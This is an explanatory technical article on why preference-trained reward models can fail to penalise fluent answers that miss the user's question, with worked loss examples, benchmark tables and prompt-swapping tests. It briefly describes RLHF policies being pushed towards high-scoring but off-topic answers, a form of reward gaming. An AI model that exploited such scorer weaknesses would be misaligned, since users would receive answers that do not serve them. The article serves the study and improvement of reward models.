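# Making reward models penalise fluent answers that miss the user's question

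## How a reward model scores an answer, and what counts as off-topic

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number. If the model works as intended, a higher number means people are more likely to prefer that response to others for the same prompt. The prompt is everything the user gives a language model to respond to, including the question, any instructions, and any context such as a pasted document. Developers build reward models because many qualities people want in an answer are hard to write down as rules but fairly easy to recognise by comparing two answers. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes three uses for the numbers: selecting training data, training a language model, and choosing among its responses once it is in use.

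A reward model gives each answer a single score, which has to reflect everything people care about, including relevance, or how far the answer addresses what the user asked for. An accurate, polite and well-organised answer is still off-topic if it deals with something the user never asked about. A good reward model would score it below a plainer answer to the user's question.

### Preference pairs

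The training data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual way of collecting them. An annotator reads a conversation, compares two replies and records a preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers usually discard how strong the preference was and keep only which reply was preferred.

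Annotators can also rank more than two responses. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, they ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 pairs.

Human labels are expensive (Lambert's example of a smaller data contract costs about $500,000), and many teams have a language model do the labelling instead. Another common method, which *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) analyses, is to sample several responses to one prompt. The best becomes the chosen response, and either the worst or a random one of the rest becomes the rejected response.

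"Chosen" means only that annotators preferred a response to the alternative, and Lambert points out that every response on offer may be wrong. Annotators also work under time pressure and disagree, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that they may reward confidence even when the answer is false. A more important problem for off-topic answers is that both responses in an ordinary pair are attempts at the same prompt, so a reward model may learn to tell them apart without learning to check either one against the prompt.

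### From pairs to a score

Developers usually make a reward model by adding a small output layer to an existing language model. The model takes the prompt and the response together as one text. The added layer converts the model's internal state at the last token (a word or a piece of one) into a single number, the reward. The prompt is therefore always part of the input, but how much it affects the reward depends on training.

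Training needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is then

P(A over B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

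The function σ turns any gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A pulls ahead. The loss, which is the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice people actually made:

loss = −ln P(chosen over rejected).

Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of about 82%, and the loss is about 0.20. If the annotator had picked the other response, that probability would have been about 18% and the loss about 1.70. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs. Each pair's contribution to the adjustment is proportional to 1 − P, which is 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a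 wide margin therefore change it very little.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model on preference pairs as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only the difference between two rewards matters, adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 2.0 therefore does not by itself show that an answer is good, and training on these pairs does not put the rewards for different prompts on a common scale. The loss also does not depend on why a response won, which could have been its relevance, accuracy, length or tone.

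### What developers do with the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N. A language model, called the policy, produces N responses to a prompt. The reward model scores each response, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. The policy's weights do not change. In *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tried this with 113 reward models and 16 responses per prompt.

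Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes further and changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with high rewards become more likely. This cycle repeats over many prompts. Because a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, developers usually subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a frozen copy of its earlier self:

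training signal = r(x, y) − β × (distance from the frozen copy).

The distance is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The constant β sets how heavily this distance is penalised.

When a reward model ranks answers in the wrong order, the consequences depend on how its scores are used. In best-of-N, a fluent answer to the wrong question can be selected only if the policy generates one in its N attempts, which is more likely when N is larger. In RLHF, each high reward for such an answer makes the policy more likely to generate similar answers in future.

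Instead of training a reward model, developers can use an LLM judge, a general language model given written instructions to rate or compare responses. Lambert reprints well-known instructions from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. They tell the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to ignore length, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. A reward model learns its criteria from preference pairs and stores them in its weights, where they are hard to read. A developer using a judge can instead rewrite the instructions to ask about relevance alone, though the judge may not follow them perfectly.

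### Relevance, fluency, correctness and constraints

Asking about relevance alone requires a definition that separates it from other qualities. Fluency is the easiest to separate, because it is how smoothly and grammatically a text reads, which a reader can judge without seeing the prompt. The rating instructions in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) give relevance and fluency separate scales from 1 to 5. Raters must score the two independently, because a response can be "beautifully written but off-topic".

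The little evidence available suggests that raters can tell fluency from relevance in practice. One of the paper's authors rated 60 pairs of texts. Twenty of these pairs compared ordinary output from language models with output from the same models after an intervention that suppressed their AI-like style. The ordinary output scored half a point higher on fluency, while average relevance was the same.

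Correctness is also separate from relevance. If a user asks "How often should I water a basil plant on my kitchen windowsill?", the answer "Once a month" is fully relevant and easy to read, but following it would kill the plant. Anand and colleagues likewise leave ordinary factual errors out of the relevance score, except when the prompt explicitly asks for verifiable or evidence-based information and the response makes no attempt to supply it.

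It is harder to decide whether an answer that breaks an exact constraint is off-topic. If the user adds "Answer in one sentence" and receives two sentences about watering, the response addresses the question but breaks an instruction. On the rating scale of Anand and colleagues, this counts against relevance, as do the wrong topic and the wrong kind of text. It makes sense to keep topic and kind of text under relevance, since a recipe doesn't answer a request for a letter. But it is better to measure whether answers follow exact constraints separately, because reward models that judge relevance well can judge constraint-following badly, and vice versa.

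Malik and colleagues provide the evidence for this. Their benchmark has separate tests for staying on topic (called Focus), for factual accuracy, and for following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". In each test the reward model has to give its highest score to the one good response among four, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Three of the scorers they tested in 2025 show the spread:

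| Scorer | Focus | Factuality | Precise instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 98.4% | 84.6% | 66.3% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 95.4% | 78.5% | 37.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 80.5% | 75.5% | 61.9% |

The scores differ partly because some tests are harder than others. Even so, the judge came last of the three on Focus but scored well above the second reward model on precise instructions. A single score for "doing what the prompt asks" would have hidden this difference.

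Low relevance is sometimes appropriate. When a user asks for help with something dangerous, the right response may be a refusal, which deliberately leaves the request unmet. The requests in the cases below are all harmless, so there is no safety reason to miss the question.

### Grades of off-topic response

Responses can miss a question by a little or a lot. For the basil prompt, a plain but adequate answer might be "When the top of the soil is dry. Every 2 or 3 days probably." This is short and slightly clumsy, but it tells the user what to do. The invented answers in the table are all better written.

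| Grade | Invented answer | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated response | "To renew your passport, complete the application form, attach two recent photographs and allow several weeks for delivery." | It answers a wholly different prompt. |
| Near-miss response | "Basil thrives in bright light. Choose a windowsill with at least six hours of sun a day, and turn the pot each week so that the plant grows evenly." | It is a good answer to a similar prompt, about light. |
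| Drift | "Regular watering is the secret of healthy basil. A thriving plant will reward you with fragrant leaves, which you can blend with garlic, pine nuts and olive oil for a classic pesto." | It starts on watering and moves away before saying how often. |
| Padded answer | "Water your basil whenever the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days. Basil belongs to the mint family, and cooks have prized it for centuries." | It answers the question and adds matter that the user has no use for. |

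Each fault takes a different kind of check to detect. The passport answer shares almost no vocabulary with the prompt, so a crude comparison of topics would catch it. The answer about light mentions basil and a windowsill, so a scorer has to check it against what the user wanted to know about them. In a real example from Malik and colleagues, a user asked for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The rejected responses were three sensible essays, one each on the bombings' effects on international relations, their environmental impact, and changes in American public opinion, but none gave the arguments the user asked for.

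When a response drifts, its opening sentence passes any topic check, and the fault appears only later. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, deliberately produced such responses by rewriting good ones to stray slightly from the user's question while staying polite and fluent.

Drifting and padded answers can look alike because both contain material that doesn't belong. One way to tell them apart is to delete that material and see whether the rest still answers the question, as it will if the response was padded, or whether nothing useful remains, which means it drifted. Padding is the mildest of the four faults, and some users would welcome the extra facts. A padded answer should therefore outscore the other three, but how it ranks against the plain answer depends on how much extra material the reader has to get through.

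At least one reward model lowers its score for padding. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) compares a reward model's scores for several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" The bare answer "Rome" received the highest final reward. When the response continued with "also known as The Eternal City", which is true but unneeded, the reward fell and then partly recovered. This result comes from one prompt and one model, so it is weak evidence about longer answers.

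A good result on one grade does not carry over to the next. Lu and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model with the Bradley–Terry loss, starting from a Google language model with about nine billion parameters. On RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark above, it ordered 96% of pairs correctly in the Chat category and 63% in Chat-Hard. When given two lengthened versions of the same good response, one that kept to the topic and one that drifted, it scored the on-topic version higher only 50% of the time, no better than chance. These sets of pairs differ in more than how far the bad answers stray, so the drop in accuracy can't be attributed to that alone. Still, a developer who had looked only at the Chat result would have had no warning that the model would do so poorly on the lengthened responses.

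Tests therefore have to cover each grade separately, and the worse answer has to be the more polished one, as in the table. They should show whether a score learned from people's preferences is still higher for the better answer.

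## Why preference training can leave relevance unlearned

Both responses in an ordinary pair are attempts at the same prompt, so an annotator who prefers one is usually reacting to something other than relevance. Many rules that don't use the prompt can predict such choices well, and a reward model may learn one of those rules.

### What a pair can measure

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its annotators express. A dataset can measure a preference for a property only if the paired responses differ in that property. If both responses in every pair are on topic, annotators' choices cannot show a preference for relevance, however much they care about it.

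How responses differ depends on how developers collect them. Annotators for two public datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. The PRISM responses were sampled independently from 21 language models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question at all. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to express diverse values and wrote four responses to each prompt. Those responses differ more in topic, so annotators had more opportunity to reject one for being beside the point.

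A small invented dataset shows what can go wrong when relevance does not vary:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| How often should I water my basil? | "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days." | "Just water it regularly." |
| How much light does basil need? | "Basil thrives in bright light. Choose a windowsill with at least six hours of sun a day, and turn the pot each week so that the plant grows evenly." | "Quite a lot of light." |

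A reward model that simply preferred the answer with more words would order both pairs correctly. For the watering question, it would then prefer the answer about light, which has 29 words, to the plain "When the top of the soil is dry. Every 2 or 3 days probably", which has 14. That choice is wrong, but nothing in the model's training data penalised it.

To rule out word-counting, the data would have to include the same two responses under both prompts, with the watering answer preferred for the watering prompt and the light answer preferred for the light prompt. A score that depends only on the response cannot fit both preferences, because it would have to rank each answer above the other. It does best by scoring them equally, which gives each answer a 50% probability of being preferred and a loss of 0.69 on each pair. A reward model has to use the prompt to achieve a lower average loss.

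Ordinary preference datasets seldom contain the same pair of responses under different prompts because, as Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, the number of possible responses is vastly larger than any dataset. The training loss then falls whenever the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses grows, even if the model ignores the prompt completely.

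A reward model's score can also depend on the prompt without measuring whether the answer is relevant to it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) note in *Poolwise*, a method for evaluating how reward models select data across many prompts, that Bradley–Terry training does not constrain a shift in score shared by all answers to the same prompt. Every answer might score three points higher under the watering prompt than under the light prompt, with no change in how the answers rank. To rank answers by relevance, the score must depend partly on how the prompt and response fit together.

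### When the data cannot show the cause

A response-only feature is a property of a response that can be seen without the prompt, such as word count, bold type, bullet points, emojis or a stock opening like "Sure, here is the response:". Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) prove in *RRM* that preference data sometimes cannot show that such a feature influences annotators' choices.

Their argument uses two quantities for each pair. S is how much better response 1 serves the prompt than response 2 does, and A is how far response 1 exceeds response 2 in some response-only feature, such as length. The probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

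P(response 1 wins) = σ( b × S + a × A + constant ).

Length has an influence of its own if a is above zero, but not if a is zero. Liu and colleagues then consider the limiting case in which S and A are perfectly correlated, so each can be calculated exactly from the other.

Suppose that A equals 2S in every pair, and that annotators care only about how well a response serves the prompt, with b = 3. Leaving out the constant, the expression inside the brackets is then 3S, which equals S + 2S, or S + A. A formula that gives length a weight of 1 therefore makes the same prediction for every pair as the true formula, which gives length no weight. This is the main step of the proof. A third formula, 1.5A, also makes the same predictions, though it leaves out the prompt altogether. More data of the same kind would not help, because all three formulas would agree on every new pair too.

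They disagree only when S and A have opposite signs, as when a polished response misses the question. In the table below, response 1 is longer in both pairs (A = 1). It serves the prompt better in the ordinary pair (S = 0.5) and worse in the off-topic pair (S = −0.5). The percentages are the predicted probabilities that response 1 wins.

| Formula | Ordinary pair | Off-topic pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3S (prompt only) | 82% | 18% |
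| S + A (both) | 82% | 62% |
| 1.5A (length only) | 82% | 82% |

Real datasets are less extreme. Some short responses win, and with enough pairs in which length and quality disagree, a developer could in principle tell the formulas apart. Liu and colleagues claim only that the two hypotheses are "not always distinguishable". However, S covers everything that makes a response serve its prompt, including accuracy, completeness and relevance, so a dataset could separate S from length very well and still contain hardly any pairs in which one response is off-topic.

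A feature that imperfectly predicts the winning response can still give a reward model a useful shortcut. Liu and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning responses are longer than the losing ones. A reward model can then reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens and always picking the longer response.

If a model gives the longer response a fixed advantage, its loss is lowest when that advantage is about 1.39, which corresponds to a predicted probability of 80% that the longer response wins. The average loss is then 0.50, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score. At that point, each of the 80 pairs that the longer response won pushes the advantage up with a strength of 0.2, and each of the 20 exceptions pushes it down with a strength of 0.8. Both totals are 16, so the advantage stops changing. To reduce the loss further, the model needs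 other information about why responses win. Learning relevance would help if the longer responses in the 20 exceptions had missed the question. If they lost because they contained false statements, learning about accuracy would help instead, and if the annotators had made mistakes, there would be nothing useful to learn.

The 80% figure is hypothetical, but a developer who saw it would have little reason to suspect a problem. On Community Alignment, the best eight-billion-parameter reward model that Movva and colleagues trained predicted 68.7% of the choices in unseen data.

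### How shortcuts get into the data

Features of the response alone can help predict annotators' choices even when annotators follow their instructions. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe how this happens with length. Annotators are told to choose the more informative response, and informative responses tend to be longer, so length predicts their choices although nobody asked for longer responses. The paper also names formatting and flattering phrases as features that correlate with annotators' choices but aren't part of a response's quality.

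Even when annotators prefer relevant responses, a reward model can learn a shortcut that depends only on the response. In Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues found that emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 34 percentage points. When they read the examples, the cause appeared to be that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, as 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

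The annotators were therefore penalising irrelevant material, as a developer would want. But a reward model can fit their choices by learning to penalise any mention of sustainability, without learning to check whether the topic is relevant to the prompt. Such a model would mark down a good answer to a question about sustainable building materials.

Without seeing the prompt, a model can predict quite accurately which of two responses people will prefer. Movva and colleagues trained a simple classifier on only the difference between the two responses' text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. On average, it achieved 77% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, and adding the prompt did not consistently help. The researchers suggest that responses often reveal what the user asked, as in an answer that begins "For a trip to Rome under $1000". If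 so, a model could judge whether an answer suits the request it implies, but it could not tell that the user had actually asked about Paris.

This result has two limitations. First, the researchers had removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, for which the prompt may matter more. Second, a simple classifier like this can use the fit between prompt and response only as far as the embeddings already represent it, while a reward model can learn to detect that fit during training.

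### What weight people give relevance

When responses do differ in relevance, how much that difference counts depends on the annotators. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studies this using two sets of ratings for the same 900 outputs. The outputs were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, four-fifths of them from language models and the rest reference texts from the source datasets. One group of crowdworkers checked each output for ten types of error, including poor fluency, factual mistakes, refusal and irrelevance. Another group gave it an overall score from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. A regression then estimated how much each type of error lowered the overall score.

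Six of the ten types lowered it. Refusing a reasonable request had the largest effect, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt had much smaller ones. The four types with no measurable effect each occurred in fewer than 1% of outputs. Irrelevance, one of the six, occurred in 2% to 7% of outputs, depending on the source of the text. It covered both going off topic and including unneeded information, so its regression weight reflects both problems.

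Hosking and colleagues also checked annotators' attention by sometimes replacing one output in a pair with the same model's output for a different prompt. Annotators rated the misplaced output lower more than 97% of the time. They even marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the prompt, probably because a poor first impression affected their other judgements. People reliably reject a response to a different prompt, but ordinary datasets seldom include such pairs, so a reward model has few examples from which to learn this preference.

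Confident writing might still distract people from a less obvious failure. To test this, Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to write in different tones, collected 1,500 new outputs and had crowdworkers check them for errors. The researchers then carefully checked a smaller sample themselves, with 300 examples for each type of error. The table compares the error rates for the normal and assertive tones.

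| Tone and type of error | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, factual | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive, factual | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Normal, relevance | 6.3% | 10.2% |
| Assertive, relevance | 3.9% | 5.3% |

Crowdworkers missed most factual errors, and missed even more when the tone was assertive. Their relevance judgements were much closer to the researchers', and assertiveness had no significant effect on them. This makes sense, because checking a fact may require a search, while checking relevance usually requires only rereading the prompt.

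Assertiveness is an obvious candidate for a shortcut. Its correlation with overall quality scores was 0.68, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the correlation for complex language was 0.53. Annotators also preferred longer outputs, up to the length at which repetition set in. These correlations do not show whether an assertive tone raised the scores or only accompanied better answers, but a reward model can exploit them either way.

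Crowdworkers rating prepared outputs may behave differently from people who want an answer to their own question. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users talk to two models at once and choose the better response. They compared the responses in about 5,200 pairs on 29 properties. GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, supplied most of the property ratings, and a regression estimated how strongly each property predicted the users' votes. Each property's result is the probability that a response wins if it is better on that property and equal on the rest, so 50% means no effect.

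Relevance was among the three most valued properties in four of the nine groups of prompts the paper highlights. It came first when the user's intent was unclear and when the prompt contained a mistake or bias. It came second for unsafe requests and third for questions of knowledge. When users wanted advice, however, the top three were rich information, length and good formatting. GPT-4-Turbo rated information and formatting without seeing the prompt, and length was a word count, so all three were measured from the response alone. Length came first in conversations about everyday matters and opinions.

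When GPT-4-Turbo chose between the responses, relevance was not among its top three criteria for any of the nine groups. Severe errors influenced its choices most. A response with fewer of them had a 76% chance of winning with GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 63% among human users. This matters to the many teams that have a language model label their preference pairs, though later models may weigh these criteria differently. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compares newer judges with people. It reports that fulfilling a potentially sensitive request, rather than refusing it, improved a response's chances about four percentage points less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with human annotators, while the other judges were closer to the humans.

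The 2023 and 2024 studies could find only the properties that the researchers had thought to include. Movva and colleagues avoided this limit with a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that learns a set of features and describes each example with a few of them. They trained one on the differences between responses in each of seven datasets and used a language model to put the features into words. They then used regression to estimate how each feature affected a response's chance of being preferred over another of the same length.

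Direct, on-topic responses did better across the datasets, as did responses with structured formatting. In Community Alignment, being direct and on topic raised the predicted chance of winning by 36 percentage points, while using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48. Formatting therefore had a larger effect than relevance, although relevance varied more in this dataset than in many others. The effect of relevance alone is probably smaller than 36 points, because a fuller description of a similar feature also mentions concrete, practical suggestions. The autoencoder also saw only the responses, so a reward model could detect even the feature described as "on-topic" without the prompt.

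Where a fault appears in a response may also matter. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) reports training reward models on three preference datasets with every response shortened. Keeping only the first 40% or 50% of each response changed RewardBench results little, and some results improved. Keeping only the first third or quarter caused a slight decline. A reward model trained only on the first halves of responses has no chance to learn that the second half should stay on topic. Its similar performance on RewardBench suggests that the second halves add little to what training teaches, and that this benchmark would not reveal this gap.

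### Why neglect is not inevitable

A reward model may still take relevance into account, because it starts as a language model trained to predict text from what comes before it, and answers usually follow their questions. Before preference training begins, its internal state is therefore likely to represent how well a response fits a prompt. Mao and colleagues, who argue that reward models overlook prompts, also say that the usual design draws on this prior knowledge. When several rules fit the preference pairs equally well, the starting point can affect which one the model learns.

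Some rejected responses do miss the question. Hosking and colleagues found relevance errors in between 2% and 7% of responses. If errors occur independently at that rate, between about 4% and 13% of pairs contain exactly one response with a relevance error, which would be thousands of examples in a dataset of 100,000 pairs. But many of these errors would be padding, and models that stay on topic more reliably would produce fewer of them.

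Training also gives extra weight to pairs that a shortcut ranks incorrectly. In the example where the longer response wins 80% of the time, a pair in which a short relevant response beats a long off-topic one gets four times the weight of a pair that length already explains. But a pair gets no extra weight when the relevant response is also the longer one, because a model that relies on length already ranks it correctly.

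The Skywork model's near-perfect score on the Focus test confirms that reward models can learn a good deal about relevance, but the model that Lu and colleagues trained failed to penalise drift. Other models also show signs of neglecting the question. Mao and colleagues found that one reward model's score gaps stayed centred near their original values when other prompts were swapped in, and *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) reports that deleting the question generally changed scores less than other cuts to the input did.

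A reward model can reach a low loss on ordinary preference pairs whether or not it has learned relevance. To find out whether it has, a developer has to keep the responses fixed, change the prompt and see how the scores change.

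## Measuring how much of a score depends on the question

A developer scores each response with its own prompt, with no prompt, and with prompts from other examples. The developer can then compare single scores, the gap between two responses to the same prompt, or the ranking of several responses. These comparisons can give different results. If a wrong prompt lowers both scores in a pair by three points, each score changes a lot, but the gap and the ranking stay the same. A reward model with stable gaps may therefore still penalise irrelevance heavily, as long as both responses are equally irrelevant to the new prompt.

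### Separating fit from other effects

Single scores can mislead too, because a reward model may score every response higher under some prompts than under others. Suppose a model gives these invented scores to two answers about basil:

| Prompt | Answer about watering | Answer about light |
|---|---|---|
| How often should I water my basil? | 3 | 2 |
| How much light does basil need? | 3 | 6 |

The watering answer scores 3 under both prompts, as if the question had no effect, but the light answer loses 4 points under the wrong prompt. A simple rule would produce all four scores. It starts from 1 and adds 2 if the answer matches the prompt, 2 for any answer under the light prompt, and 1 for the light answer under either prompt.

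We can isolate the effect of matching by adding the two scores under the right prompts (3 + 6 = 9) and subtracting the two under the wrong prompts (2 + 3 = 5). Any effect of one prompt alone or one answer alone appears once in each sum, so it cancels out. The remaining 4 points are the bonus for matching, counted once for each answer.

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) separates these effects in a similar way for the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The researchers used pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic attribute, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and scored each response under both prompts in the pair. The reward model gave about 0.24 points more under the white or male version, whichever version the response was written for. Responses also scored higher under the version they were written for, by about 0.09 points for race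 and 0.15 for gender. Because of this second effect, even a small change to a prompt can affect how responses are ranked.

### Removing the question from mathematical reward models

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* reports tests of this kind on reward models for mathematics. One experiment used a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters and 32 solutions to each question from four benchmarks. The researchers measured how much each reward changed when they deleted the question, the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything but the final answer. Deleting the question generally changed the rewards least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

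They then gave the reward models a wrong question instead of no question. Shuffling the questions, so that solutions were paired with questions they did not answer, changed the rewards more than deleting the question did. Replacing the numbers in the original question with random ones changed the rewards most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

An invented example suggests why. A question asks for the cost of 12 pens at £3 each, and the solution multiplies 12 by 3 to get £36. Without the question, a reader can still work out what it probably was and check the multiplication. If the question now asks about 15 pens, the same solution is wrong and its reward should fall. A developer would therefore hope for a large change in reward after altering the numbers, provided that the rewards of correct solutions fell. The paper's comparison cannot confirm that they did, because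 it uses only the size of each change, not its direction.

The paper concludes that these models check for consistency without really understanding the problem. This may be a serious weakness when judging mathematical reasoning, but it matters less when judging relevance, because much of that task is checking that an answer is consistent with its question.

The researchers also had the reward models choose among several solutions. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks. An outcome model scores a solution as a whole, while a process model scores each step. For process models, the researchers used the last step's score. The Skywork model chose among 16 solutions from a seven-billion-parameter mathematical language model, and the two Llama models chose among 8 from a much weaker, general-purpose model.

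| Reward model | No selection | With the question | Without the question | With a shuffled question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process model, 1.5 billion parameters | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Llama outcome model, 8 billion | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama process model, 8 billion | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Selection added only 2.1 percentage points in the first row, so the 0.4-point drop from removing the question is weak evidence that the question hardly matters. The Llama outcome model had added 10.4 points, and it lost 3.0 of them without the question.

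Shuffling the questions did more damage than removing them. With the wrong questions, both Llama models chose slightly worse solutions than the policy produced without selection. A larger Skywork model with seven billion parameters kept nearly all of its advantage when the question was missing but lost nearly all of it when the question was wrong. The harm from wrong questions shows that these models were not ignoring the question.

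Even a perfectly stable ranking would not prove that a reward model fails to penalise off-topic answers. Every candidate in these experiments was an attempt at the same question, so they differed little in relevance. Solutions also tend to show what the question was, as the one about pens does. A stricter test would add a candidate that correctly solves a different problem, as benchmarks of near-miss answers do.

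These models also learned from solutions labelled correct or incorrect rather than from people's preferences, so the reward estimates the probability that a solution is right. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model can learn relevance from preferences.

### Reward gaps under swapped prompts

Mao and colleagues swapped the prompts given to QRM-Llama3-8B, a general-purpose reward model, using response pairs from two of its training datasets. They calculated the gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses under the original prompt, and then under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under the random prompts stayed centred near their original values.

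A good reward model should clearly prefer "Water it when the top of the soil feels dry, usually every two or three days" to "Just water it regularly" under the watering prompt. Both answers are useless under a prompt about renewing a passport, so the gap between their scores should shrink. If the gap stays the same, the model must be rewarding something it would reward under any prompt, such as length or detail.

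The result therefore supports the claim that the responses largely determine the gap, but it does not show that the model gives high scores to off-topic answers. Both responses miss the new prompt, so penalising them equally would leave the gap unchanged.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Mao and colleagues turn this observation into a measurement. They treat a reward as the sum of two parts: a prompt-free reward, which stays the same whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related reward, which depends on the prompt and the response together. The gap between two responses then splits in the same way:

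total gap = prompt-free gap + prompt-related gap.

Mao and colleagues explain that the prompt-free gap describes which response the reward model would prefer if the prompt were unknown. The prompt-related gap is the extra preference that comes from knowing the prompt.

The prompt-free part of a response's reward can be estimated by averaging its reward over many prompts, but a few extreme scores can distort that average. In an example from the paper, response A scores 1,000,000 on one prompt in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while response B scores 0 on that one prompt and 1 on the rest. The average reward is 1,000 for A and 0.999 for B, although B scores higher on 99.9% of prompts.

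The researchers therefore average preferences instead of rewards. Write g(x) for the total gap under prompt x, and g₀ for the prompt-free gap. As before, σ turns a gap into a probability. The prompt-free gap is the value of g₀ for which

average over prompts of σ( g(x) − g₀ ) = 1/2.

Subtracting g₀ leaves preferences that favour neither response on average. In the example above, g₀ is about −1.0, which favours B, because σ cannot exceed 1 and so the rare prompt has almost no influence.

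The condition comes from an argument about mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Mao and colleagues require that the prompt-related part contain no information about which response the model prefers when the prompt is unknown, and that the prompt-free part contain no information that comes only from the prompt. An absurd split, with an infinite prompt-related gap for every pair, would meet both requirements, because the gap would always give the same result and so carry no information. To exclude this, they look for the split whose prompt-related results are as unpredictable as possible. They prove that a split satisfying the condition above is optimal.

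A binary search is enough to find g₀. The average falls steadily as g₀ rises, so a developer can try a value, check whether the average is above or below 1/2, and halve the remaining range. The method needs no second reward model, but the existing one has to score both responses under every prompt in the sample.

Suppose the gap is 3.0 under the original prompt and 2.8 and 2.6 under two others, and that all three prompts are equally likely. The search might go as follows:

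| Value tried for g₀ | Average of σ( g(x) − g₀ ) | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.69 | Try a higher value |
| 3.0 | 0.45 | Try a lower value |
| 2.5 | 0.57 | Try a higher value |
| 2.8 | 0.50 | Stop |

The prompt-free gap is 2.8, so only 0.2 of the 3.0 gap under the original prompt is prompt-related. If another model's three gaps were 3.0, 0 and −3.0, its prompt-free gap would be 0 and its whole gap under the original prompt would be prompt-related. An ordinary accuracy test would give both models the same result, because each scores the chosen response 3.0 higher under the original prompt.

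The answer also depends on how much weight each prompt receives. In theory, a prompt's weight should be proportional to how likely it is to have produced the two responses. Developers can calculate that likelihood if they generated the responses with a language model they can access. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the remaining weight equally among random prompts.

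That choice can change the result substantially. With gaps of 3.0, 0 and −3.0, raising the original prompt's weight from one third to 80% moves the prompt-free gap from 0 to about 2.5. If the original prompt has all the weight, the entire gap counts as prompt-free, which Mao and colleagues describe as a pessimistic estimate. Prompt-free gaps from two reward models are therefore comparable only if the developer used the same prompts and weights for both.

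The split doesn't measure relevance either. A prompt-related gap can arise because one response is on topic, is more accurate for that prompt, or follows an instruction about length. Mao and colleagues advise against using the prompt-related part directly as a score, since real reward models may not be a simple sum of two parts.

### Training first on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use the split mainly to choose training data. If a pair has a large prompt-free gap, the reward model already scores the chosen response higher without the prompt, and more training on that pair could strengthen the shortcut. If the gap is small or negative, training must either increase the prompt-related part or correct a bias towards the rejected response, both of which are useful.

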